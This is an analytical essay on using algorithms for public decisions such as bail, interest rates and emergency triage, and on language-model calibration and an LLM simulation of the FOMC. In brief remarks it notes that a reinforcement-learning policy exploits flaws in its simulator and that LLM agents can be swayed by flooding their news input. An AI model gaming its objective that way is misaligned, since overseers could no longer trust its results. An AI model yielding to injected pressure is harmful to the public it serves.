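A randomised trial does not rely on natural differences between judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. The judge still made every decision, so such a trial is possible even where the law requires a human to decide.

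The trial can show whether advice reduces errors even though nobody sees what detained people would have done. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without advice, the judge releases 600, of whom 60 fail to appear. With advice, she releases 650, of whom 62 fail to appear. Let *N* be the number in each group who would fail to appear if released, which random assignment makes equal apart from chance. The number of people wrongly detained is then

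without advice: 400 − (*N* − 60) = 460 − *N*

with advice: 350 − (*N* − 62) = 412 − *N*

The advice prevents 48 needless detentions and leads to two more failures to appear, whatever *N* is, because *N* cancels when one line is subtracted from the other.

This works only if the recommendation affects the defendant through the judge's decision alone. Telling a defendant that the algorithm predicts he will flee may change his behaviour directly. The decision in one case also must not affect the outcome in another.

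The same trial gives only a range for how well the algorithm would perform if it decided alone. The width of that range is proportional to the number of cases that the human refused and the algorithm would accept, which D'Amour calls the "ambiguous set". This set was small in Dane County. When the judge decided without the algorithm's advice, only 9.4% of cases ended in cash bail that the algorithm would not have required, because the algorithm was usually harsher than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore conclude that the algorithm alone would have classified defendants worse than the judge did, at least for failure to appear and new violent crime.

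Researchers can also calculate bounds without a trial. In the table, between none and all of the 400 detained defendants would have failed to appear if released, so the overall risk is between 6% and 46%. That range needs no assumption about the judge, but it's too wide to help a county with a 20% threshold. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) narrows such ranges by limiting how much the unseen group can differ from the observed one. If the detained defendants' risk is 0 to 20 points higher than that of the released, the overall risk is between 10% and 18%, and release is the right policy. If the gap can exceed 25 points, release may be the wrong policy. The true gap in this invented example is 30 points, so the narrower range would have misled the county.

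Someone therefore has to defend the assumed gap, perhaps with evidence from a related outcome, such as whether rejected loan applicants defaulted on other loans. When Rambachan and colleagues varied the assumption using data from a large Australian bank, which applicants counted as high or low risk changed considerably.

### Proxy targets

Even when every outcome is recorded, the model may be predicting a proxy target instead of what the institution cares about. Courts care about crime but usually record arrests, and hospitals have used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill she is. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which sets out a framework for such proxies, notes that proxies and missing outcomes can occur together, since courts see re-arrests only among people they have released.

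*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that a risk model should use all the data available. That view can fail when police catch offenders at different rates in different places. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, and the police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood but only a quarter in the second. The re-arrest rates are then 10% and 5%. A model that includes the neighbourhood will predict arrests more accurately than one that leaves it out, but it will rate defendants from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous as those from the second, although both groups are equally likely to reoffend.

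To find out where arrests are a poor proxy for reoffending, an institution has to measure reoffending in another way, because more arrest records won't expose the error. It could survey victims in at least a sample of cases, for example, and check whether arrests track reoffending equally well for different groups. A judge isn't tied to a proxy as a program is, but if she learns about reoffending from arrest reports, she is relying on the same one, perhaps without realising it.

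### Calibration and stated confidence

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for its other probabilities. A model that gives every patient the hospital's average risk is calibrated, even though it can't tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. To measure calibration, researchers often group forecasts into probability bands, compare the average forecast with the actual rate in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of cases. The result depends partly on where they draw the bands.

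A model that is calibrated for one population may not be calibrated for another. Suppose a hospital tests patients whose predicted risk of a heart attack is above 9%. Its model gives one group of patients a 5% risk because 50 of 1,000 past patients with the same recorded facts had heart attacks. Then the ambulance service starts sending the hospital sicker patients with those same recorded facts, and the true figure rises to 150 in 1,000. The model still gives 5%, so the hospital tests none of them.

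Unusual cases can make a model more confident when it should be less so. A common type of model adds up a score *s* and converts it into the probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). Suppose the score is half the number of a defendant's earlier arrests, minus 3. Eight arrests, the most of any defendant in the data, give a probability of 73%. If a faulty merger of databases records 20 arrests for someone, the model gives him a probability of 99.9%, although the data included nobody like him.

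A language model can state its confidence in words, but that confidence is not always reliable. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each and had them state the probability that their answer was right. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than this baseline. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, though it was one of Google's more recent models. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

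The leading models recognised questions whose answers they couldn't know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day, and usually put their confidence at 25%. That is encouraging but a long way from Knightian uncertainty, since the test listed four possible answers and one of them was always right. The test also compared the models with only one person and doesn't cover the newest models.

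Small models do much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The cause may lie more in how models express confidence than in what they have learned. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have an internal signal that tracks their accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting a model's internal activity to align the two greatly reduced the error. Training had a similar benefit in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), where most of the remaining errors came with low confidence.

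These repairs may stop working when conditions change. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that even informative self-assessments get worse when this happens. Developers can also rescale an algorithm's confidence to fit a set of held-out cases, but that correction works only as well as those cases resemble new ones.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) comes closer to testing Knightian uncertainty. It put 36 questions with no objective odds to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four answered "cannot be determined" or an equivalent on only six questions, and they agreed on a definite answer to five others. The screening was preliminary and the models are now old, but the result suggests that an official can't detect such uncertainty just by checking whether several models agree.

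### Does Knightian uncertainty always call for a human?

A program that divides 100% of the probability among listed outcomes leaves none for events that nobody thought to list. Danielsson and Uthemann think the worst financial crises are surprises almost by definition, because an authority that saw one coming would have acted to prevent it. To prepare for such events, an office can watch for cases unlike any in its records, keep spare capacity, and prefer actions it can undo. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (2023) collects strategies that practitioners use against hard-to-predict events and notes that these strategies need only readily available data and computing power.

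People don't foresee these events either, but they may respond better when one happens. A nurse who sees something bizarre can stop following the procedure, while a program carries on unless someone has built in a way to stop it.

Felin and Holweg (2024) make a more ambitious case for human judgment. They argue that AI imitates past data, while people can form a theory of how something works and run experiments that produce new data. Their example is heavier-than-air flight. A model trained on the record of failed attempts would presumably have predicted more failure, but the Wright brothers had a theory and tested it.

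The Wright brothers' example shows that people can reason beyond the data, but not that they usually do. Many other inventors had theories of flight and crashed, and a public office has to plan for officials of ordinary ability. The brothers could also try out one glider after another, while a judge or a rate committee has little freedom to experiment on the public. And a person with a new theory can use it to redesign the rule, without deciding each case.

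Critics of the human-only view add that officials facing a new situation lack data too, and that a simple rule may beat both the official and a complex model. A complex model has to estimate many weights, and with few cases it fits chance patterns in the data. A simple rule's predictions may be slightly off on average but vary much less from sample to sample, so its total error can be smaller. Gigerenzer, Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein tested this idea by comparing simple heuristics with multiple regression across 20 environments. *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, in Behavioral Scientist, presents the comparison as evidence for simple methods. *Psychological AI* describes a method for predicting failure to appear in court that selects a few facts, fits their weights and rounds them, giving up precision for better predictions.

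This evidence supports using simple rules when data are scarce or conditions drift. It supports their use less strongly in truly new situations, because school dropout, flu and missed court dates all recur often enough for researchers to test competing methods against outcomes. Researchers can't do this for events that have happened only once.

A rule can still choose an action without a trustworthy probability. Suppose a court is deciding whether to detain one of the defendants whose risk is somewhere between 6% and 46%. With a threshold of 20%, wrongly releasing him counts four times as much as wrongly detaining him. If the court detains him and the risk is really 6%, the expected loss is 0.94, compared with 0.24 for release, so the regret is the difference, 0.70. If it releases him and the risk is really 46%, the expected loss is 1.84, compared with 0.54 for detention, so the regret is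 1.30. A rule that minimises the largest possible regret would detain him, but a rule that requires firm evidence of danger before detaining anyone would release him. A computer can apply either rule, but the choice between them decides whether the defendant or the public bears the risk created by the uncertainty, and the court couldn't settle that choice by collecting more data on flight risk.

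## Could an algorithm set interest rates?

A rate committee has to act on estimates it can't fully trust, and its choice affects who bears the risk of a mistake. If it keeps the rate too high, some people lose their jobs unnecessarily, and if it keeps the rate too low, prices rise faster and wages and savings buy less. In the United States, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) of the Federal Reserve, or Fed, makes this decision. Its twelve voting members hold eight scheduled meetings a year. Economists proposed replacing such officials with a rule long before anyone could have built an AI to do their job.

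### From Friedman's rule to "Milton"

The economist Milton Friedman wanted the Fed to increase the amount of money in the economy by the same few percent every year, whatever was happening to prices or jobs. He thought policy changes took so long to work, and the delay varied so much, that officials who tried to steady the economy often made it less stable. His rule needs no forecast and almost no judgement, and he liked to say that a computer could do the job.

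Friedman's rule assumes that spending grows roughly in line with money. Several central banks adopted targets for money growth in the 1970s and 1980s, but the relation broke down, partly because banks and savers changed their habits. Goodhart first stated his law in a discussion of British monetary policy. In 2003 Friedman said that targeting the quantity of money had not been a success.

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a biographer of the former Fed chairman Alan Greenspan, revived the idea of letting an algorithm set interest rates in a New York Times essay on 26 November 2026. The main claim of the essay, *Price Stability. Max Employment. Leave It to the Bots*, is that thanks to advances in AI "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come" (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve*). Mallaby calls the system Milton, a name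 Fitzgerald has adopted after making the same case on his blog for nearly two decades.

Friedman might not have recognised an AI-run Fed as his idea. He wanted the central bank to ignore economic news because he thought officials couldn't use it well, but an AI-run Fed makes sense only if a machine can use that news better than they do.

Some advocates of fixed rules doubt that anyone can. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed*, which appeared shortly before Mallaby's essay, points out that credible estimates of how much AI will raise productivity differ by roughly a factor of ten. Earlier in 2026 the Fed saw no chance that it would raise its rate, yet it did so in September and by November looked ready to do so again. Cato therefore wants a rule tied to observable figures, such as inflation and unemployment. If AI makes the economy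 more productive, those figures will reflect the change and the rule will adjust the rate accordingly.

In October, Adam Posen, an economist who has worked at the Fed and the Bank of England, discussed the Fed's position with Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Banks in a Bind*. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, had just said that another rise wasn't urgent and that the Fed had time to gather information. Posen thought it had nearly all the information it needed and was far behind on inflation. He had in mind three more quarter-point rises by April, though he didn't think it mattered much whether the next one came before or after the midterm elections. Posen and Williams had access to the same published figures. A rule would have given a single answer regardless of the election date, but that answer could have been wrong.

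A central bank that follows a rule is also easy to predict. *At Jackson Hole, global central bankers glimpse dystopian AI future* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier warned at the Fed's August symposium that AI traders may soon know what central bankers will do before the bankers do, and may find ways to profit from it. He sees a case for central banks being less open, although many people credit decades of clearer communication with calming markets.

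Anyone could run a published algorithm before the central bank did. In ordinary months this would mostly help, since lenders could adjust mortgage and bond rates in advance. The traders Brunnermeier describes are predicting the decisions of human committees, so keeping humans in charge wouldn't remove the danger.

### The Taylor rule

The best-known rule for interest rates comes from the economist John Taylor, who published it in 1993. With everything in percent, it is

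rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below what it could produce without pushing up inflation. The 2 at the start is Taylor's assumption about the neutral rate, the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target. When inflation is on target and the gap is zero, the rule gives a rate of 4%.

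If inflation rises by one point, the rule raises the rate by one and a half points, because inflation enters the formula twice. The extra half point restrains spending, because if the rate rose only as much as inflation, borrowing would cost the same as before in real terms.

Somebody has to choose the figures that go into the formula. ANI's *US Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh calls for task force* reports that in September 2026 the FOMC raised its rate to a range of 3.75% to 4%, and that its members' median projection was for inflation of 3.7% in 2026 and 2.3% in 2027. If the output gap is zero, the rule gives 2 + 3.7 + 0.85 = 6.55% with the 2026 figure and 2 + 2.3 + 0.15 = 4.45% with the 2027 figure. Two officials could therefore apply the same rule and get rates more than two percentage points apart. One could say that the Fed should respond to the inflation people are suffering now, and the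 other that a rate change takes a year or more to work and should respond to the inflation expected by then.

Taylor has often said that he didn't mean central banks to follow the formula mechanically. He wanted them to think in terms of a rule and explain any departures from it, which makes his rule a form of decision support.

The output gap causes more trouble than inflation does, because nobody can observe what an economy could have produced. Economists estimate it, and they revise their estimates for years. Suppose inflation is 3% and the first estimate of the gap is −1%. The rule gives

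2 + 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 5%

A year later, economists revise the gap for the same month to +0.5%. The rule now gives

2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 5.75%

The 1.5-point revision moved the prescribed rate by 0.75 points, three of the Fed's usual quarter-point steps, even though nobody misapplied the rule.

Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Fed, showed in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001) that this is a serious problem in practice. He calculated what the Taylor rule would have prescribed from 1987 to 1992 using only the information the Fed had at the time, and the results differed considerably from those based on revised data. In later work on the 1970s, he argued that officials had badly overestimated how much the economy could produce. A Taylor rule using those estimates would have prescribed rates that were too low, as the actual rates were.

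Better technology could solve part of this problem. The Wall Street Journal's *How AI could improve economic policymaking* predicts that AI will make central banks more accurate, because inflation figures arrive weeks late and statisticians revise employment figures months afterwards. A program that reads shop prices every day could well shorten the delay in inflation figures. It can't do the same for the output gap, because even in hindsight the size of the gap depends on which model of the economy one believes.

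This also weakens Cato's argument that a productivity boom will show up in the data and the rule will respond. If AI lets firms produce 1.5% more than economists realise, the true gap is 1.5 points lower than the estimate, and the rule sets the rate 0.75 points too high until someone notices. But faster growth may also raise the neutral rate, in which case the 2 at the start of the formula would be too low. It isn't obvious which error would be larger.

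Fed officials disagree about how the AI boom affects inflation. Kevin Warsh, the chairman, has long held that AI could let the economy grow without worsening inflation. *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that many of his colleagues think AI is pushing prices up for now, because building data centres takes so many chips and so much electricity and copper. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. The past data used to fit an algorithm would contain no boom of this kind, and the officials have no experience of one either.

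### A committee of AI agents

The Taylor rule uses two facts about the economy, while a language model can read everything a committee member reads. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates the FOMC with twelve AI agents, each playing one of the real voting members. The agents run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

Before a simulated meeting, each agent gets a description of its member's career and leanings, economic figures as they stood at the time, and the Fed's previous statement. Each agent then recommends a rate on its own. The agents next discuss the economy, with junior members speaking first so that they don't just follow their seniors. In a second round, each names the rate it favours. The chair then proposes a rate and everyone votes. If a majority dissents, the proposal fails and the committee adopts the median of its members' preferred rates.

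Kazinnik and Sinclair ran this for all 218 FOMC meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. They also used a mathematical voting model to combine the agents' initial opinions without any discussion. The errors below are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Method | Mean error, all 218 meetings | Mean error, 74 meetings where the rate changed | Correct on rise, cut or hold |
|---|---|---|---|
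| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 12.8 | 90.8% |
| Mechanical voting on the same opinions | 7.5 | 13.6 | 93.1% |
| Assuming no change | 12.6 | 37.0 | 66.1% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 35.0 | 28.4% |

Mechanical voting was about as accurate as discussion, so nearly all of the forecasting power came from the opinions the agents formed before they talked. The discussion did produce agreement. When the researchers removed the round on the economy or the chair's opening remarks, dissent rose by about 40%.

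An average error of 8.3 basis points is less impressive than it looks beside the Fed's usual steps of 25, because each simulated meeting starts from the true previous rate. The Fed leaves that rate unchanged about two times out of three, so a forecast of no change is already close. On the 144 occasions when the Fed held, that forecast was exactly right, while the simulated committee was off by about 6 basis points on average. The committee's advantage over a no-change forecast comes entirely from the 74 meetings where the Fed moved.

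Even there, the simulated committee did worst when the Fed made its largest rate changes. At an emergency meeting in March 2020, the Fed cut its rate by 100 basis points, while the simulated committee cut by about 35. To fight inflation in 2022, the Fed raised its rate by 75 basis points at each of four successive meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair describe the simulated rises as 50-basis-point steps, but the rates they list imply smaller ones.

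| Meeting | Fed's change | Simulated change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 (emergency) | −75 | −35 |
| October 2008 | −50 | −100 |
| March 2020 (emergency) | −100 | −34.5 |
| June 2022 | +75 | +35.5 |
| July 2022 | +75 | +37.5 |
| September 2022 | +75 | +22.5 |
| November 2022 | +75 | +25.5 |

In October 2008, the simulated committee cut rates twice as much as the real one. In the other cases, it moved them in the right direction, but by half as much or less.

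The four rises of 2022 add up to 300 basis points for the Fed and 121 for the simulation. That gap never built up during the test, because every simulated meeting started from the Fed's actual rate. The test therefore doesn't show what would have happened if the simulated committee's own decisions had carried over from one meeting to the next. It might have caught up by raising rates for longer, or it might have fallen further behind while inflation became harder to stop.

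### Is the simulation remembering the answers?

GPT-4o's training data included decades of financial news, so it may have memorized the Fed's decisions. When Kazinnik and Sinclair prompted it to recall each decision without any economic data, it correctly stated the rate change for 97.2% of the meetings.

They still think the simulation isn't copying from memory. Its mean error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings before October 2023, when the model's training data end, and 9.1 for the 22 meetings after that. Moreover, nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings that the model could recall correctly, so copying would have prevented errors like the one in March 2020.

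These are good arguments against copying, but the later meetings are weak evidence that the simulation can forecast. Over those 22 meetings the Fed cut its rate by 175 basis points in total and never raised it. A forecast of no change at every meeting would therefore have been wrong by an average of 175/22, or about 8 basis points, slightly less than the simulation's average error. With so few meetings, the difference could easily be chance.

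Forecasts made before a meeting are the clearest test. An early version of the system wrongly forecast a cut at one of the April and June 2026 meetings and a rise at the other. The Fed held rates at both. The researchers then corrected the system and began freezing each forecast in the week before the meeting, so that nobody could adjust it afterwards. The first frozen forecast, for July, was 3.58%. It was right, because the Fed held again, with the midpoint of its target range at 3.625%, but simply assuming no change would also have been right.

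Even a perfect match with the FOMC wouldn't show that the policy was good. Many economists think the Fed waited too long to raise rates in 2021, and an exact copy would have waited just as long. Similarly, the Taylor rule's terrible score shows only that the Fed didn't follow the rule. Goldberg had the patients' true diagnoses, so he could show that models of his clinicians outperformed the clinicians themselves. A copy of a rate committee might also improve on the original by being more consistent, but we couldn't check this because nobody knows what the correct interest rates were.

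### Whose values, and whose pressure?

Kazinnik and Sinclair also used their committee for experiments that nobody could run on a real one. They invented a second half of 2026 in which unemployment climbs from 4.3% to 5.4% while inflation excluding food and energy stays at about 3.3%. The committee would need to raise rates to fight inflation but lower them to protect jobs. They gave the same data to three versions of the committee. The first had the actual members of mid-2026. In the second, they replaced four of the twelve members with former officials known as hawks, who worry more about inflation, and in the third, with four doves, who worry more about jobs.

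| Committee | Rate at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Four hawks added | 4.06% |
| Actual members | 2.96% |
| Four doves added | 2.38% |

Changing who holds a third of the seats produces a gap of 168 basis points between the hawkish committee and the dovish one. At the first meeting, the added hawks wanted a rate only 37 basis points higher than the added doves did, but the difference grew over four meetings because each decision started from the previous one.

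Some of this is probably disagreement about facts, since a hawk may expect high inflation to last longer. Value weights can produce the same split when everyone accepts the same forecast. Suppose the committee measures the harm from a policy as

(inflation − 2)² + *w* × (output gap)²

where *w* is how much a shortfall in output counts against missing the inflation target. If the committee holds the rate, inflation will be 3% and the gap zero, so the harm is 1. If it raises the rate, inflation will be 2.5% and the gap −1%, so the harm is 0.25 + *w*. Raising is better whenever *w* is below 0.75. A member who sets *w* at 0.5 votes to raise, and one who sets it at 1 votes to hold.

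Congress has told the Fed to pursue stable prices and maximum employment but has never specified *w*, how to weigh one against the other. At present, the weights depend on whom presidents and others appoint to the committee. Anyone who built Milton would have to choose a value for *w* or let the system learn one from its training data, in which case the builder might never see it.

Stating the goal in words may not be enough to control a system made of language models. When Kazinnik and Sinclair changed the committee's mandate to inflation alone, the rate during the 2021–22 surge went up by only about 6 basis points per meeting. They attribute this partly to the Fed's habit of moving gradually. The agents' assigned personalities seem to have mattered more than their formal instructions, although the 6-point figure isn't directly comparable with the 168 points, which built up over four meetings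 in a different scenario.

In another experiment, the president demanded a rate one percentage point below the current one. When only the chair knew about the demand and proposed exactly that rate, the other members voted it down, and the final rate was 3.80% instead of 3.81%. When the president made the demand in public, the final rate fell by about 10 basis points, although the message contained no news about the economy. A public demand for a one-point rise raised the rate by about 10 basis points. The voting rule can therefore block a chair who gives in to the president, but not pressure that also changes the other members' minds.

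Human officials may give in to pressure too. Kazinnik and Sinclair point to Richard Nixon, who pressed Fed chairman Arthur Burns for lower rates before the 1972 election while running a campaign of planted criticism. But their experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o has learned how officials react to presidents or just moves toward any number repeated often enough in its input. The second would be worse in a system that set rates, because anyone who wanted cheaper credit could try to flood the news it reads. The Taylor rule doesn't use news as an input, but a president could still pressure the people who estimate the output gap, and a half-point change in their estimate would be hard to spot.

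### Training a program to find the best policy

A program could also look for a good policy without copying anybody. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually favours those that score well. For interest rates, economists first fit a model of the economy to past data. The program sets a rate, the model calculates inflation and the output gap for the next quarter, and the program receives a penalty calculated with a formula like the harm formula above. After many simulated years, the program settles on a rule that keeps the penalty low.

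Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer used reinforcement learning to find rules for setting interest rates in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (2021), with American data from 1987 to 2007. Their rules kept inflation and output closer to their targets than common rules or the Fed's actual decisions did. This is closer to evidence of good policy than a match with the FOMC, because the score depends on the economy and not on what officials did. However, the economy here is a model, and the comparison assumes that people would have behaved the same way under the new rules. Economists call the objection to this assumption the Lucas critique. The data also end just before the financial crisis.

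Some researchers have tried to meet the first objection by building simulated economies, such as *ABIDES-Economist* (2024), in which households and firms learn too. If the central bank changes its rule, the other agents can change their spending or prices in response. But their reactions are only as realistic as the simulator, and a program that searches for the lowest penalty will exploit any flaw it finds. For example, a policy that works because simulated households never run out of savings would fail in a real economy. Central banks can test such policies in several models and distrust any that works in only one.

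### What central banks use AI for now

Central banks have so far mostly automated the early parts of the decision. *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (Mustacchi, 2026) describes how the European Central Bank (ECB) uses AI to help collect, clean and analyse large amounts of data. ECB economists have also built a machine-learning model of inflation, described in a 2023 working paper by Michele Lenza, Inès Moutachaker and Joan Paredes. The model combines many decision trees, each of which sorts past months by conditions such as energy prices or wages. It gives a range of likely inflation rates instead of a single figure, and its central forecasts were close to those of the central banks' own staff, who use judgement as well as models. The ECB's Governing Council still sets the interest rate.

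Much of the Fed's public discussion of AI concerns its effects on the economy rather than its use in making decisions. Warsh has set up five task forces to review how the Fed works, including one on productivity and jobs. Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy* reports that Fed staff have modelled scenarios in which AI displaces workers or disappoints investors. Warsh stressed that these were illustrations, not predictions.

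He has also said that AI will change how the Fed itself works. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is made* (2026), which relays a reporter's post, he expects this change to come from better forecasts and complains that economists now "torture data with old-fashioned models" to find the trend in inflation. Under this plan, AI would improve the advice the committee receives, but its members would still vote on rates.

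Even an algorithm that only advises can have a large effect on the rate. Under the Taylor rule, an inflation forecast that is 0.2 points too high raises the prescribed rate by 0.3 points, which is more than a normal step. Mustacchi asks who remains accountable when AI shapes the information behind a decision, and that question applies even while people still vote on the rate.

### Routine decisions and crises

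A central bank sets interest rates on a schedule, but it also has to keep the financial system working when banks are failing, and an algorithm is much less suited to that job.

One reason is the shortage of cases. A committee that meets eight times a year makes 344 scheduled rate decisions in 43 years. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a figure of one crisis year in 43 for a typical OECD country. Pooling the OECD's 38 members would give about 38 crisis years, but many of them belong to the same event. The 2008 crisis hit a large part of the group at once, so it provides much less evidence than a dozen separate crises would.

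The list of actions is also longer, and some of them have to be invented. The central bank has to decide which banks to lend to and what security to accept, and the government may have to decide whether to rescue a failing bank. On the day of its emergency cut in March 2020, the Fed also announced that it would buy at least $700 billion of bonds, and in the following weeks it created new programmes to lend to companies and local governments. The simulated committee could only choose a rate, so even if it had cut by the full 100 basis points, it would have done only part of what the Fed did that month.

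Predictability is also more harmful in a crisis, because banks that know exactly when the algorithm will rescue them can take more risk. Human officials can leave banks unsure whether they will be rescued, but may be tempted to rescue everyone once a crisis begins.

An institution could let an algorithm set the rate in ordinary months and defer to people in a crisis, but somebody would have to define a crisis in advance. A trigger based on market panic would probably have worked in 2008 and 2020. But the simulated committee did worst in 2022 and 2023, when its mean error was 22.6 basis points, compared with 12.8 during the financial crisis. Inflation was high in 2022 and 2023, but most banks stayed open, so the trigger would have left the algorithm in charge for most of that period.

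The algorithm could also hand control to officials whenever inflation was far from anything in its recent data. The drawback is that it would hand over more often, but this might also be useful because it would give officials practice. If they took charge only in financial crises, they would get almost none, since a typical country would need them about once in 43 years.

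## Could an algorithm decide which patients come first?

Emergency departments have far more cases to learn from than central banks do. Triage nurses in the United States sort more than 100 million visits a year, and it is often clear within hours whether a nurse judged the urgency correctly. That should make triage one of the easier high-stakes roles to automate, but so far the medical software that acts without a clinician does much narrower jobs. The formulas that affect patients most determine who is offered an organ.

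### Five levels of urgency

More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. A nurse assigns the level by working through a few questions in order. A patient who needs an immediate life-saving intervention is level I. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused or in severe pain is level II. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the patient will need, such as blood tests, X-rays or intravenous fluids. Two or more means level III, one means level IV and none means level V. Worrying vital signs can move a level III patient up to level II.

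The scale therefore combines predictions of how sick the patient is and how much work she will make for the department. More work doesn't always mean a sicker patient, since someone who needs an X-ray and a blood test may be safe to wait.

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, measured how often nurses assign the wrong triage level. They reviewed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments from 2016 to 2020 and used each patient's later treatment to work out the right level. Nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients, rating them less urgent than they were, and over-triaged 28.9%. Nurses recognised only 66% of the critically ill. A department can miss a third of its critically ill patients and still have a low under-triage rate, because few patients are critically ill.

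The standard is harsh, since it assumes that the nurse could have known at the door what doctors learned later. When Sax and colleagues counted only the more serious mismatches, under-triage fell to about 1% of visits and over-triage to about 7%. But some errors look avoidable. One large group of under-triaged patients needed concentrated glucose, and more than half were taking insulin or another diabetes drug that can cause dangerously low blood sugar. A program with access to pharmacy records could have warned the nurse.

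Nine patients are over-triaged for each one under-triaged. A missed emergency is much worse than a needless rush, but over-triage can also harm patients because, unlike a decision to test a single patient, moving one person up the queue moves others down. If one doctor spends 15 minutes on each patient and the nurse has wrongly put four people ahead of a woman with sepsis, she waits an extra hour even though the nurse rated her correctly. Nurses also put 61% of all patients in level III, so the scale does little to show who should go first among most of the waiting room. Any test of an algorithm therefore has to report both over-triage and under-triage.

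### AI triage in real departments and on paper

The largest recent experiment to compare AI-supported triage with the usual scales is also hard to believe. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports on 18,000 adults who came to an Istanbul hospital in the autumn of 2024. A computer assigned equal numbers of them to three methods: the ESI, the European Manchester Triage System, and Infermedica, a commercial program that recommends an urgency category from the patient's symptoms and history. Nurses did the triage in all three groups. Patients in the Infermedica group waited 15 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the ESI and 35 for Manchester, and their odds of dying in the department were 61% lower than in the Manchester group.

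These would be extraordinary effects for a change in how nurses sort patients, especially as the study excluded anyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for life-saving treatment. Several of its figures are also inconsistent. The "poor" risk category covers patients with severely impaired vital signs, who should have been excluded, yet it contains 20% of the Manchester group and 10% of the Infermedica group. If those labels describe patients' condition on arrival, the two groups already differed before triage.

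Boğa reports a triage error rate of 0.93% with Infermedica, based on a review of 300 patients' charts. Two errors in 300 would be 0.67% and three would be 1%, so no whole number of errors gives that rate. Boğa also calls the study observational even though allocation was random, and the ethics approval is dated seven months after the last patient's visit. The study doesn't separate over-triage from under-triage. A hospital shouldn't buy Infermedica on this evidence, although these problems don't prove that it is bad at triage.

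There is little other evidence from real care. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* found six studies from 2020 to 2025, with between 146 and 22,272 patients, which it describes as observational studies, cross-sectional evaluations and development trials. Another 2025 review, summarised in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care*, counts five randomised trials among seven studies from almost the same countries. The two reviews probably cover some of the same studies but classify them differently.

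Studies of language models have mostly tested whether they match decisions clinicians had already made. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. The best model chose the same ESI level as the physicians 61.7% of the time. A program that put every patient in the Californian data in level III would have matched the nurses 61.4% of the time. The comparison is loose because the Greek hospital has a different mix of patients, but it shows how little overall agreement can mean. Overall agreement also counts errors equally, whether a model rushes a patient with a sprained ankle to a doctor or leaves one with sepsis in the waiting room.

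Other studies often report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* reports values from 0.125 to 0.899 in earlier tests of language models. That range is so wide that a hospital can't predict how its own system would perform from results elsewhere.

How a study checks triage decisions also matters. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* followed real patients prospectively in Riyadh. After a physician had triaged each patient as usual, researchers entered the patient's details into GPT-4. A consultant then reviewed the cases in which GPT-4 and the physician disagreed. If both had missed the same internal bleed, the case would have counted as agreement and the consultant would not have reviewed it.

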